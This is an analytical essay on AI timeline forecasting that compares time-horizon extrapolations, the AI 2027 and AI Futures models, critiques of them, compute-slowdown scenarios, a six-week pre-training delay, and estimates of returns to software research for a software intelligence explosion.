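Suppose the 80% time horizon is two hours and doubles every five months. If an automated coder needs a horizon of one working year, or about 2,000 hours, it is ten doublings away and arrives in 50 months. This calculation needs no estimate of effective compute.

Forecasters who extrapolate capability trends still use effective compute, because a trend over calendar time can't account for changes in spending or for AI's help with research. They treat the time horizon as a function of effective compute. To estimate how much effective compute must grow for the horizon to double, they divide its recent growth, in orders of magnitude, by the number of doublings over the same period.

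Let *g* be the number of doublings a year and *D* the number still needed. As before, effective compute grows by *c* + *a* OOMs a year, where *a* comes from algorithms. Each doubling then takes (*c* + *a*) / *g* OOMs, and the remaining gap is

*G* = *D* × (*c* + *a*) / *g*

The wait is the gap divided by the growth rate:

*T* = *G* / (*c* + *a*) = *D* / *g*

The algorithmic rate cancels out, because a forecaster who overestimates it also overestimates the training requirement by exactly enough to leave the date unchanged. The table applies this to the example, with physical compute growing 3.6x a year. The last column shows the wait if the forecaster had instead taken a requirement of 4.3 OOMs from another source.

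| Annual multiplier | OOMs per doubling | OOMs for ten doublings | Wait, requirement from the trend | Wait, requirement fixed at 4.3 OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 0.36 | 3.6 | 4.2 years | 5.0 years |
| 3x | 0.43 | 4.3 | 4.2 years | 4.2 years |
| 6x | 0.56 | 5.6 | 4.2 years | 3.2 years |
| 10x | 0.65 | 6.5 | 4.2 years | 2.8 years |

The same thing happens if later doublings are easier than earlier ones. If each doubling takes 10% less effective compute than the one before, it also takes 10% less time, whatever the rate of algorithmic progress. But the cancellation requires effective compute to keep growing as fast as it did when the forecaster measured the trend, and a slowdown in chip purchases would prevent that.

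It also requires the forecaster to use the same growth rate in both steps. In 2026, AI Futures Project found a mistake of this kind in its own model. The code left out AI's current help to researchers when estimating the growth in effective compute behind the observed trend, so that estimate was too low. It included that help when projecting forward, so the forecast dates were too early. If true growth were 1.1 OOMs a year and the first step used 1.0, the forecast wait would be about 9% too short.

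### The AI 2027 model

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superhuman by the end of 2027, along with a model of when a superhuman coder would arrive. A superhuman coder is a stronger milestone than the automated coder. It is an AI as productive as a company would be if all its engineers were as good as its best one, worked 30 times faster and had 30 copies each.

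The model extended METR's 80% time horizon, starting from 15 minutes. Eli Lifland, one of its two main forecasters, gave a 45% probability to exponential growth, in which every doubling takes the same effective compute. He gave another 45% to superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less effective compute than the last, and 10% to growth in which doublings get harder.

The model also let AI speed up the research that improves algorithms, but it contained an important error. The team had assumed that if AI made researchers twice as productive, software would improve twice as fast for as long as that lasted, which ignores diminishing returns. Lifland explained the error in AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of a podcast on AI safety research.

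We can use Davidson's growth law to roughly estimate the size of the error. If research effort is already growing steadily, permanently doubling it makes cumulative research, in the long run, twice what it would have been. With an *r* of 1.25, software efficiency ends up 2.4 times higher. If efficiency grows 3x a year, that is a one-time lead of about nine months, whereas the AI 2027 model gave researchers an extra year of progress every year.

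### titotal's critique

In June 2025, the pseudonymous blogger titotal, a computational physicist, published a long critique of the model, much of it about the superexponential curve.

If the first doubling takes time *T*₀ and each later one takes *d* times as long as the one before, with *d* below 1, infinitely many doublings take a total of *T*₀ / (1 − *d*). With a first doubling of 4.5 months and a *d* of 0.9, the time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months. The starting horizon does not appear in the formula, so an AI with a horizon of 15 nanoseconds would reach an infinite horizon on the same day as one with a horizon of 15 minutes.

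In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* (2025), the AI 2027 team accepted the arithmetic but argued that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because how easy a doubling is depends on how capable the AI already is. This is a fair defence of the curve, but it means the forecast depends on knowing how far along the curve present systems are, and the data provide little evidence of that.

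titotal also ran the model backwards and found that it implied AI had slowed research down in earlier years. The team traced this to a bug. The code was supposed to interpolate the amount by which AI speeds up research, from 0.1 (a 1.1x speed-up) at the start to 7.5 (8.5x) for a superhuman coder. It interpolated the whole multiplier instead, so halfway through the simulation research ran 3.06 times as fast rather than 1.87. Fixing the bug moved the median date back by nine months. Together with corrections from another critic, Peter Johnson, and a few of the team's own, the median with Lifland's parameters moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

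The two sides agreed that many curves fit the past data. titotal fitted two superexponential curves that had the same number of free parameters and matched METR's measurements almost equally well. One reached an infinite time horizon by 2030, while the other reached only a few months.

The team kept the superexponential curve for theoretical reasons and concluded that they should have given it more than 45%. They argued that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon. If developers can build such an AI with a finite amount of compute, the time horizon must start doubling faster at some point. Lifland added that the longest tasks all draw on similar skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, while short tasks need many kinds of specialised knowledge. Going from a 1,000-year horizon to a 2,000-year one may therefore be easier than going from one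 minute to two.

The first argument does not establish when growth would speed up, and the team conceded that it might stay close to exponential until shortly before the end. For the second argument, Lifland estimated how hard various jumps would be before checking what his estimates implied for the curve. They implied that it was too steep at short horizons compared with long ones. He kept the curve because he found no better function that was equally simple, and changed his median *d* only from 0.9 to 0.92.

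Small changes in *d* matter because they compound, and their effect depends on the horizon an automated coder needs, which is also a judgement. Daniel Kokotajlo, *AI 2027*'s lead author, has written that he does not know whether a horizon of one month would be enough or whether it would have to be 100 years. The table continues the earlier example, starting from a two-hour horizon with a first doubling that takes five months.

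| Horizon an automated coder needs | Every doubling equal | Each 8% easier (*d* = 0.92) | Each 10% easier (*d* = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month | 2.7 years | 2.1 years | 2.0 years |
| One working year | 4.2 years | 2.9 years | 2.7 years |
| 10 working years | 5.5 years | 3.5 years | 3.1 years |
| 100 working years | 6.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.4 years |

If each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last, the choice of threshold matters less, because the AI passes through the longest horizons quickly. If every doubling is equally hard, the same choice moves the forecast date by more than four years.

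### The AI Futures Model of December 2025

At the end of 2025, AI Futures Project replaced the 2027 model with the AI Futures Model, which still estimates the effective compute needed for an automated coder by extending the time horizon trend. It then simulates how effective compute will grow, allowing for slower growth in investment and staff and for AI's help with research. Like Davidson's model, it assumes that each gain in software efficiency takes more research than the last.

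With median parameters, the old model forecast the superhuman coder for January 2027 if time horizons grew superexponentially and for September 2028 if they grew exponentially. The new model forecasts it for December 2031, 3.25 to 5 years later. AI Futures Project divided the five-year difference among four causes.

| Change to the model | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before the superhuman coder arrives | 2 years |
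| New parameter values, mostly for the time horizon trend | 1 year |
| Slower growth in the leading company's compute and staff | 1 year |
| The supply of compute for experiments limits research | 1 year |

The first row combines the correction for diminishing returns with lower estimates of how useful AI would be along the way. None of the four causes is a new measurement of the rate of algorithmic progress. The team wrote that improving the model had changed their views more than new evidence had.

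Lifland's parameters gave a median date of late 2030 for the automated coder. He moved his own forecast to 2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and for shortages of training data, and put a 10% chance on a date after 2085. Kokotajlo's median was late 2029.

When Kokotajlo replaced superexponential growth with exponential growth in his forecast and changed nothing else, the predicted arrival of the automated coder moved five years later, to 2034. When he also used the faster doubling time of about four months seen since 2024, the prediction was 2030.

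That faster pace might not last. Kokotajlo suspected that companies had sped up progress by rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. Once reinforcement learning takes up most of their training compute, they can't keep expanding it as fast. The choice of doubling time matters as much as the choice of curve. In an exponential forecast, ten doublings take 40 months at four months each, and 70 months at the seven-month average that METR found for 2019 to 2025.

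### New anchors in 2026

In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. METR had released a new version of its measurements, and newly tested models had stayed on the faster trend. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

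These two changes explain most of Kokotajlo's shift. Cutting the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, with nothing else changed, shortens a four-year wait by about 13 months. Lowering the threshold from three years to one removes 1.6 doublings, which shortens the wait by at most another six months.

Later in 2026, AI Futures Project added two other ways to find the requirement. The team now prefers coding uplift, the factor by which AI help speeds up software engineers. In the simple version, the quantity (uplift − 1) doubles at a steady pace:

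*T* = doubling time × log₂ [(uplift of an automated coder − 1) / (present uplift − 1)]

Kokotajlo's medians are a 2x uplift at present, a 5-month doubling time, and a 20x uplift for an automated coder. Reaching 20x takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The table changes one of his inputs at a time.

| Input changed | Wait |
|---|---|
| None | 21 months |
| An automated coder's uplift is 32x | 25 months |
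| Doubling time is 3.5 months | 15 months |
| Present uplift is 4x | 13 months |
| Present uplift is 1.04x | 44 months |

The threshold matters much less than it did for time horizons, because the plausible values lie within one doubling of each other. The present level matters more, and the evidence on it conflicts. The 1.04x figure is the low end of the 1.04x to 1.2x range found in a METR study. METR thought its results were too low, because engineers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. The 4x figure is the average from an April 2026 survey of Anthropic's staff, who probably overestimate it.

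The doubling time also rests on thin evidence. The uplift reported in Anthropic's surveys rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, which means (uplift − 1) doubled about every two months. But the first figure was a median among 30 of the heaviest users of the company's coding tool and the second was a geometric mean, so they are not directly comparable. The later survey also concerned an unusually strong model, Mythos Preview. AI Futures Project corrected for that and got a doubling time of about 3.5 months. Better measurements may be hard to get. AXRP's host, who worked at METR at the time, said on the podcast that engineers no longer wanted to give up AI for an experiment.

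The third method uses revenue. The forecasters related the leading AI developer's annual revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that combines many benchmarks, and found that revenue had grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the index. They then guessed how much revenue a company would have when it first had an automated coder.

The algorithmic rate cancels out here too. The index rises by about 15 points a year, and the team converts points into effective compute by equating 15 points with a year of growth at the present rate. Doubling the estimated growth rate would also double the number of OOMs in 15 points.

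All three methods gave similar dates for the automated coder, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. Their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent measurements would be, because the same people chose the parameters for all three, and Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before he chose his parameters for the full model. The methods also share one projection of how effective compute will grow, so an error in it would affect all three. With another team member's parameters, the updated model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030, which he thought was too confident and lowered to 60%. These forecasts assume that companies go as fast as is technically possible.

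### Kwa's simpler model

Thomas Kwa of METR distrusted the role of time horizons in the AI Futures Model. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (February 2026), he reported that changing the parameter *d* alone could move the forecast arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. He thought time horizons were too poorly defined to settle the value of *d*.

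His alternative has 8 parameters instead of 33 and does not use time horizons at all. Software efficiency *S* grows according to

d*S* / d*t* = (*L* / (1 − *f*))^α × *C*^ζ × *S*^(1 − β)

where *L* is human labour, *C* is compute and *f* is the share of research tasks that AI can do. As in Davidson's model, automation lets people concentrate on the remaining tasks. The exponents α and ζ set how much extra labour and compute help. A higher β means that ideas get harder to find faster, and 1/β is roughly Davidson's *r*. The share of automated tasks depends on effective compute, *C* × *S*:

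*f* / (1 − *f*) = (*C* × *S* / *E*)^*v*

Here *E* is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and *v* sets how quickly automation increases as AI improves. Kwa let 1/*v* range from 1.5 to 4.2. Raising automation from 50% to 73% would then take 4.5 to 67 times as much effective compute.

Kwa assumed that software efficiency was growing 5x a year in January 2026, that compute would grow 2.6x a year until 2029 and then more slowly, and that AI could already do a quarter to a half of research tasks. The median simulation reached 99% automation of AI research in 2032. Several of his assumptions delay this date. In his model, AI never automates every task, the remaining human tasks always slow down the rest, and capabilities never grow superexponentially.

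In his sensitivity analysis, β and 1/*v* delayed the date most, and the other parameters had modest effects. Even a β of 0.9 gave a median of 2034, and slow automation pushed the median into 2036 only when 1/*v* was above 3.6. A date after 2036 would require both a high β and slow automation. He concluded that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or somebody deliberately slows it. He built the model in about 15 hours and could not test it against earlier years because AI automated so little research before 2025.

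The rate of algorithmic progress matters more in this model than in the AI Futures Model, because nothing in it offsets the effect. Going from 37.5% automation, the middle of Kwa's range, to 99% takes 6.3 OOMs of effective compute if 1/*v* is at the middle of its range. If compute grows 2.6x a year, this takes 8.8 years when algorithms improve 2x a year, 5.7 years at Kwa's 5x, and 4.5 years at 10x. These figures ignore both the later slowdown and AI's help with research.

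Kwa's sensitivity ranking cannot show this effect, because he gave a single figure for the 5x but ranges for most of the other parameters. He did name the measurement of algorithmic progress as one of the two main uncertainties behind AI timelines. The other, how effective compute translates into automation of real tasks, is at least as important in the same simplified calculation. The wait at 5x a year runs from 3.0 to 8.4 years across his range for 1/*v*.

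He suggested estimating *v* from several coding uplift studies done at different times, which would measure how much automation rises in a year. Dividing that rise by the yearly growth in effective compute would bring back the cancellation, and with it the question of what shape the trend has.

### Removed or moved?

For forecasts of the automated coder over the next few years, taking the requirement from a capability trend removes most of the direct effect of an error in the algorithmic rate. But the forecaster then has to choose the trend's current slope, its shape and the level that counts as success. In the worked example, varying the algorithmic rate from 2x to 10x a year moved the date by 2.2 years when the requirement came from elsewhere. When the requirement came from the trend, varying the threshold and shape across plausible values moved the date by 4.9 years, even with the slope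 held fixed.

A time horizon can be only loosely related to the work a company actually does. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, forecasts that at the end of 2026 AIs will have a 50% time horizon of years to decades on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, but a 90% horizon closer to hours or days on the same tasks. An AI could therefore pass a one-year threshold on one set of tasks while engineers were still essential for the rest.

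An interviewer on AXRP asked Lifland whether someone with different intuitions could just as legitimately put the infinite horizon in 2045 instead of 2027. Lifland said this problem is unavoidable until forecasters agree on a trend and on what its levels mean. He now puts 90% probability on superexponential growth, mostly for the theoretical reasons he gave to titotal.

The range of dates is still probably narrower than Kwa's 2028 to 2049. If AI barely sped up coding before 2025 and already makes engineers 1.5 or 2 times as fast, automation is rising too quickly to fit easily with a date in the late 2040s. New measurements can also correct a trend's slope within months, as they did in April 2026, whereas researchers have disagreed about the algorithmic rate for years. But these corrections depend on continued measurement, and by the time of Lifland's interview, the best models had a time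 horizon of about 14 hours, close to the limit of what METR's tasks could measure.

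## What happens to arrival dates if compute growth slows?

Physical compute and algorithms have improved together for most of the past decade, so a forecaster who credited too much of the growth to one of them often still got the total right. If compute growth slows while algorithms keep improving at the same rate, those errors will no longer cancel, and forecasts will depend more on the rate of algorithmic progress than they did before.

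In Kwa's model for METR, the growth of compute falls from 2.6x a year to 2x in 2030 and then gradually to 1.25x in 2058. As a harsher and simpler case, suppose the drop from 2.6x to 1.25x happens all at once. The remaining wait stretches by the ratio of the old growth rate to the new one:

stretch = (log₁₀ 2.6 + *a*) / (log₁₀ 1.25 + *a*)

Again, *a* is the growth from algorithms in OOMs per year. The table applies this to a forecaster who thinks 4 OOMs of effective compute remain.

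| Annual multiplier | Stretch | Wait, no slowdown | Wait, slowdown now | Wait, slowdown in three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 1.80 | 5.6 years | 10.1 years | 7.7 years |
| 3x | 1.55 | 4.5 years | 7.0 years | 5.3 years |
| 6x | 1.36 | 3.4 years | 4.6 years | 3.5 years |
| 10x | 1.29 | 2.8 years | 3.6 years | 2.8 years |

Forecasters who assume algorithmic progress of 2x and 10x a year disagree about the arrival date by 2.8 years if compute growth doesn't slow, and by 6.4 years if it slows immediately. If algorithmic progress is 3x a year, the slowdown raises its share of the growth in effective compute from 53% to 83%, so a given percentage error in the rate of algorithmic progress moves the date much further.

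A slowdown three years away (last column) doesn't change the forecast if algorithms improve 10x a year, because AI arrives first. At 2x a year, it delays arrival by two years. The gradual slowdown in Kwa's model matters less. If compute growth falls from 2.6x to 2x a year, the wait is only 15% longer when algorithms improve 3x a year, and 11% longer at 6x.

If compute growth slows, forecasts that extrapolate capability trends also depend on the rate of algorithmic progress, which cancels out only while effective compute grows at its old pace. Ten doublings of the time horizon at five months each take 4.2 years. After the sudden drop in compute growth, they would take 7.5 years if algorithms improve 2x a year and 5.4 years if they improve 10x a year.

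### The argument that algorithms would slow too

All of this assumes that algorithms improve at the same rate whatever happens to compute. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker argue that slower compute growth would also slow algorithmic progress. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which need chips, so if the supply of chips grows more slowly, the number of experiments does too.

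Their model has two parts. The time horizon depends on effective training compute, and algorithmic efficiency *A* grows according to

d*A* / d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

where *E* is the compute a company spends on experiments. As in Davidson's growth law, a positive β means that ideas get harder to find, and λ sets how much extra experiments help. In the long run this gives

growth rate of *A* = (λ/β) × growth rate of *E*

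If experiment compute and training compute grow at the same rate, the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute, so a halving of compute growth would also halve the growth rate of the time horizon.

A forecaster who accepts this can extend a time horizon trend without knowing the algorithmic rate, by multiplying future compute growth by the past ratio of horizon growth to compute growth. But a compute slowdown then causes a much longer delay. In the example above, a drop from 2.6x to 1.25x a year cuts compute growth, measured in OOMs, by a factor of 4.3. Algorithmic progress would slow from 3x to 1.3x a year, and the 4.5-year wait would become 19 years.

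That figure is somewhat too high, because algorithmic progress would not slow as soon as compute growth did. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker ignore this delay on the grounds that it lasts only months when compute grows quickly, but it would last longer if growth dropped to 1.25x. If research speed is proportional to experiment compute (a λ of 1), algorithmic progress takes about 1.6 years to fall to half its old pace, and the wait is about 16 years.

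Their own forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its compute spending up to 2030, in which growth stays close to its historical rate until about 2028 and then slows. An AI with a one-month time horizon at a 50% success rate arrives in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the trend implies. At an 80% success rate, the same horizon arrives seven years later than the trend implies. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the time before they arrive falls after the slowdown. For the same reason, the slowdown affects the slow rates most in the last column of the table.

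The delays grow if extra compute brings diminishing returns. When Whitfill, Snodin and Becker allowed for this, the delay to a one-week time horizon at 50% reliability rose from two years to seven.

They tested part of the theory on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the models use the same algorithms but differ in training compute. Time horizons rose with compute along roughly the same line in both families, over about four orders of magnitude. Ten times the compute gave about 2.8 times the horizon. They did not consider this decisive because the line levelled off somewhat at the top.

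The test supports only the link from effective compute to time horizons. It cannot show that algorithmic progress depends on experiment compute, because the algorithms in each family never change. The historical record doesn't settle this either. Compute and time horizons both grew steadily from 2019 to 2025, which we would expect whether chips or a steadily growing research staff drove algorithmic progress. The long delays therefore rest mainly on the assumption that experiments are the only input that matters.

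### How much of algorithmic progress depends on compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker also sketched a version of the model in which research needs labour as well as compute. They used earlier estimates for OpenAI that give labour a weight of 0.67 in research and compute a weight of 0.33, and staff growth of 1.6x a year. In this version, halving compute growth cuts time horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

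The difference is larger in a deeper slowdown, because staff growth still contributes to algorithmic progress when compute growth has almost stopped. With these weights and compute growing 2.6x a year, compute and staff growth each account for about half of algorithmic progress. The next table shows how much longer the wait becomes if compute growth drops to 1.25x a year and none, half or all of algorithmic progress slows in proportion.

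| Annual multiplier before the slowdown | None depends on compute | Half depends on compute | All depends on compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 1.8 | 2.5 | 4.3 |
| 3x | 1.6 | 2.3 | 4.3 |
| 6x | 1.4 | 2.1 | 4.3 |
| 10x | 1.3 | 2.0 | 4.3 |

How much algorithmic progress depends on compute affects the stretch more than the rate of progress does. Raising the rate from 2x to 10x changes the stretch by about 0.5 in the first two columns, while going from no dependence on compute to full dependence changes it by 2.5 or more.

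Forecasters disagree about how much weight to give labour and compute. Kwa attributes 12% to 35% of the returns to research to labour and the remaining 65% to 88% to compute, roughly the reverse of the OpenAI estimate. He described his parameters as educated guesses. With his middle value and a staff that doubles every year, compute supplies about four-fifths of algorithmic progress, and the wait at 3x a year becomes 3.2 times as long.

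Automating AI research could make up for some of the lost growth. In Kwa's model, raising the automated share of research tasks from 50% to 90% puts five times as much human labour on each remaining task. That makes research only about 1.4 times as fast with his middle value for the weight on labour, but about 2.6 times as fast with a weight of 0.67. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker exclude this kind of gain. The central dispute about a software intelligence explosion is whether such gains could fully make up for a shortage of chips.

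Companies would also adapt. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the time horizon measure, predicted that limits on compute would slow the time horizon trend "somewhat", but that more investment in algorithms would make up part of the loss.

Algorithmic progress could also depend on compute in another way, because some improvements help only in larger training runs. In Davidson's hypothetical example, a rate of 3.3x a year would fall to 2.5x if training runs stopped growing. That would lengthen the wait under slow compute growth by about a quarter, which is less than the difference made by the disagreement over experiments.

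If growth slows to 3x a year for all of a company's chips, the time to arrival seems more likely to stretch by a factor of two to three than by 1.55. Both sets of weights make compute a substantial input to research, but not the only one. Substantial help from AI researchers would reduce the factor.

### Anthropic's account of its own progress

Anthropic's recent models are the best evidence that algorithms can advance without larger training runs. Kaplan gave 10²⁶ FLOP, including post-training, as an upper limit for most of its 2026 models, and backslashN also quotes a remark that many used "considerably less". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic founder, attributed much of the recent gain in capability to training methods that get more from the same compute or less, according to the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 (*AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法*, 2026).

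Some of the gain in capability came after pre-training. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same prediction error after pre-training but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. The tests used different settings for different models, so small gaps mean little.

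This evidence counts against any forecast in which progress stops when training runs stop growing. It is much weaker evidence against Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, whose argument is about experiments. A company can keep its largest training run the same size for a year while running many more small ones to test ideas, and their theory predicts that algorithms would keep improving in that case. Kaplan still describes compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

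To refute the theory, a company would have to keep up its algorithmic progress while its experiment compute grew slowly. Anthropic's account contains no evidence that its experiments were short of chips.

### A six-week training delay

The same distinction explains a very small estimate from the AI Futures Project. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to give it time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the learned settings that anyone would need to copy it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling the delay "very substantial" for a race in which American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

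Lifland (2026) reported in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days in the AI Futures Project's modelling, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate.

A simple calculation gives a much longer delay than two to three days. If the company permanently lost six weeks of growth in physical compute, the delay would be about 20 days if algorithms improved 3x a year throughout, and about 15 days at 6x a year. If algorithmic progress also stopped for those six weeks, the delay would be the full 42 days. The delay would therefore be only two to three days if the company recovered nearly all the lost growth when it resumed.

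This is plausible if four conditions hold. Research has to continue during the delay, as Lifland's estimate assumes. The improvements found in those weeks have to work in the postponed run, which can also use any chips that arrive in the meantime. Researchers have to be able to test new methods without a new frontier-scale run. And the existing models have to be nearly as useful for research as the postponed one would have been. If research ran about 5% to 7% slower for six weeks, we would expect to lose two or three days.

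Lifland's other estimates fit this explanation. If, throughout takeoff, Anthropic waited 14 days before using each new model for research, full automation of AI research would arrive about two weeks later. That is several times the effect of the six-week delay, because a waiting period repeatedly holds back the AI systems that speed up research. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the group's takeoff model and found that a 14-day wait postponed superintelligence by 37 days. They said the delays were modest because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

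The six-week estimate depends on how much post-training relies on better pre-trained models. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, find it plausible that current pre-trained models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. If they are wrong, a pause in pre-training would delay more of the work that follows pre-training.

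Larsen and his co-authors consider a longer restriction, a cap on how well pre-trained models may predict text. They warn that under such a cap companies would keep finding better algorithms without using them, and could then catch up quickly if the cap were lifted or broken. How much they could catch up depends on how fast algorithms improve. After a one-year cap with research continuing at full speed, the unused improvements would be equivalent to 3 times as much training compute if algorithms improve 3x a year, and 10 times as much if they improve 10x. Larsen and his co-authors would therefore prefer to limit algorithmic research as well.

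## Could an error in measured efficiency growth overturn the case for a software intelligence explosion?

In a software intelligence explosion, AI keeps speeding up progress by improving its own software on a fixed stock of chips. This requires the returns to software research, *r*, to be greater than 1. Researchers estimate *r* by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Many of these estimates are so close to 1 that a modest error in either growth rate would move them from one side of 1 to the other.

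### Where the threshold comes from

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, explain the threshold with imaginary AI researchers who write papers. At first the available chips can run one AI, which writes one paper a month, and it takes two papers to double software efficiency. Each doubling lets the same chips run twice as many AIs. If the second doubling takes six papers and the third takes 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If the second and third take only 3 and 4.5 papers, the three doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. If that pattern continued forever, efficiency would become infinite after eight months.

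In general, each doubling needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the one before. The AI workforce is also twice as large, so

time for the next doubling = 2^(1/*r* − 1) × time for the last one

This factor is below 1 whenever *r* is above 1. *r* is about 0.6 in the first example and about 1.7 in the second. No real explosion could go on forever, because *r* must fall to zero as software approaches the physical limits of the hardware.

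The estimates of *r* come from research done by people, and Eth and Davidson assume that AI researchers would face the same returns.

### What the estimates measure

Most of the evidence comes from a 2024 paper by Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Anson Ho, summarised in Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* It covers five kinds of software.

| Software | Kind of efficiency | Central estimate of *r* |
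|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, a chess program | Computing time for a given strength of play | 0.83 (standard error 0.15) |
| Linear programming solvers | Speed | 1.1 |
| Computer vision | Training compute | 1.4 (90% range 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Reinforcement learning | Amount of training data | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logical formulas | Speed | 3.5 |

The chess estimate is based on the best data. Stockfish's developers estimate how much each update strengthens the program and record how many tests they ran on proposed changes, which measures research effort. If the error in the estimate of *r* follows a bell curve, the chance that *r* is above 1 in chess is about 13%.

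For the other four fields, the researchers had only an average rate of efficiency growth over several years and a count of people publishing papers, so they put more weight on chess. They did not regard the results as strong evidence that software alone could drive an explosion. Still, all five figures are far above their estimate for the whole US economy, about 0.25.

The kind of efficiency also matters. The argument about AI researchers depends on a fall in the compute needed to run AI, which lets the same chips run more AI researchers. The vision estimate is about training compute, and the reinforcement learning estimate is about data.

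Eth and Davidson thought these figures were too low for modern AI. They at most doubled *r* to account for post-training, and at most doubled it again for improvements that make AI more capable rather than more efficient. This gave a best guess of 1 to 4, which they cut to between 0.5 and 2 because past researchers had a growing supply of chips and the AI researchers in their scenario would not. They put the probability of a software intelligence explosion between 30% and 60%, assuming that AI has fully automated research, hardware stays fixed and nobody deliberately slows progress.

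### An error in either growth rate

The estimate of *r* is proportional to the measured growth rate of efficiency, so if the true halving time is twice the measured one, the true *r* is half the estimate. Annual multipliers have to be converted to logarithms first, so measuring 3x per year when the true figure is 2x overstates *r* by about 60% (ln 3 / ln 2 ≈ 1.58).

Ho's survey for Epoch AI makes this correction in the other direction. Ho thinks software efficiency is now improving about 10x a year, rather than the 3x behind most estimates of *r*, and concludes that *r* should rise several-fold. The ratio of the two growth rates, ln 10 / ln 3, gives a 2.1-fold increase.

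Even that holds only if research effort grew at the same pace in both periods. Ho is unsure how fast software improved before the recent surge in post-training. If software progress sped up because companies hired more researchers and bought more chips, then research effort also grew faster, and the correct *r* rises by less than 2.1-fold or not at all.

An error in research effort has an equally large effect in the opposite direction. Davidson's 2023 report estimated that effort in computer vision had grown 20% a year. The newer vision estimate of 1.4 uses a halving time of 9 months, or continuous growth of 92% a year, which implies that effort grew roughly 66% a year. The next table combines the two halving times measured for vision with these two figures for effort.

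| Halving time | Effort grows 20% a year | Effort grows 66% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 16 months | 2.6 | 0.8 |
| 9 months | 4.6 | 1.4 |

All four values describe the same field over roughly the same years. Changing the halving time changes *r* by a factor of 1.8, and changing the measure of effort changes it by a factor of 3.3. Part of the difference arises because the newer estimate counts only authors who had published on both computer vision and deep learning, and deep learning was still a small field in 2012.

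It is also hard to decide whose research effort to count. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, point out that language models use residual connections, which came from computer vision, so a count of papers about language misses some of the research that improved them. Counting only the staff and chips of AI companies misses academic research, which has probably grown more slowly. Including it would therefore lower the estimated growth of research effort and raise the estimate of *r*.

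### From 1.4 to 1.2 in five adjustments

For a simulation in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Thomas Houlden adjusted the vision estimate to describe AI research in about 2030, with hardware fixed.

| Adjustment | Resulting *r* |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's estimate for computer vision | 1.4 |
| Double it, because cheaper training also makes AI more capable | 2.8 |
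| Multiply by 1.45 for post-training | 4 |
| Cut by a quarter, because compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Multiply by 9/16, because the scale of hardware stops growing | 1.7 |
| Subtract 0.5, because researchers will have used up some easy improvements by 2030 | 1.2 |

Davidson and Houlden use a factor of 2 to convert gains in training efficiency into research labour. When training becomes twice as efficient, a company can train a better model with the same chips. Davidson and Houlden assume this improvement is as useful as doubling the number of copies of the old model twice. Small machine learning experiments suggested 1.7 doublings, and studies of human productivity suggested 2.5.

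They also estimated *r* without this conversion, counting only reductions in the compute needed to run AI. Gains in training efficiency carry over only partly to running AI, which lowers the estimate from 1.4 to about 1. Other ways of reducing this compute, such as training a small model to imitate a large one, raise the estimate to between 1 and 2.

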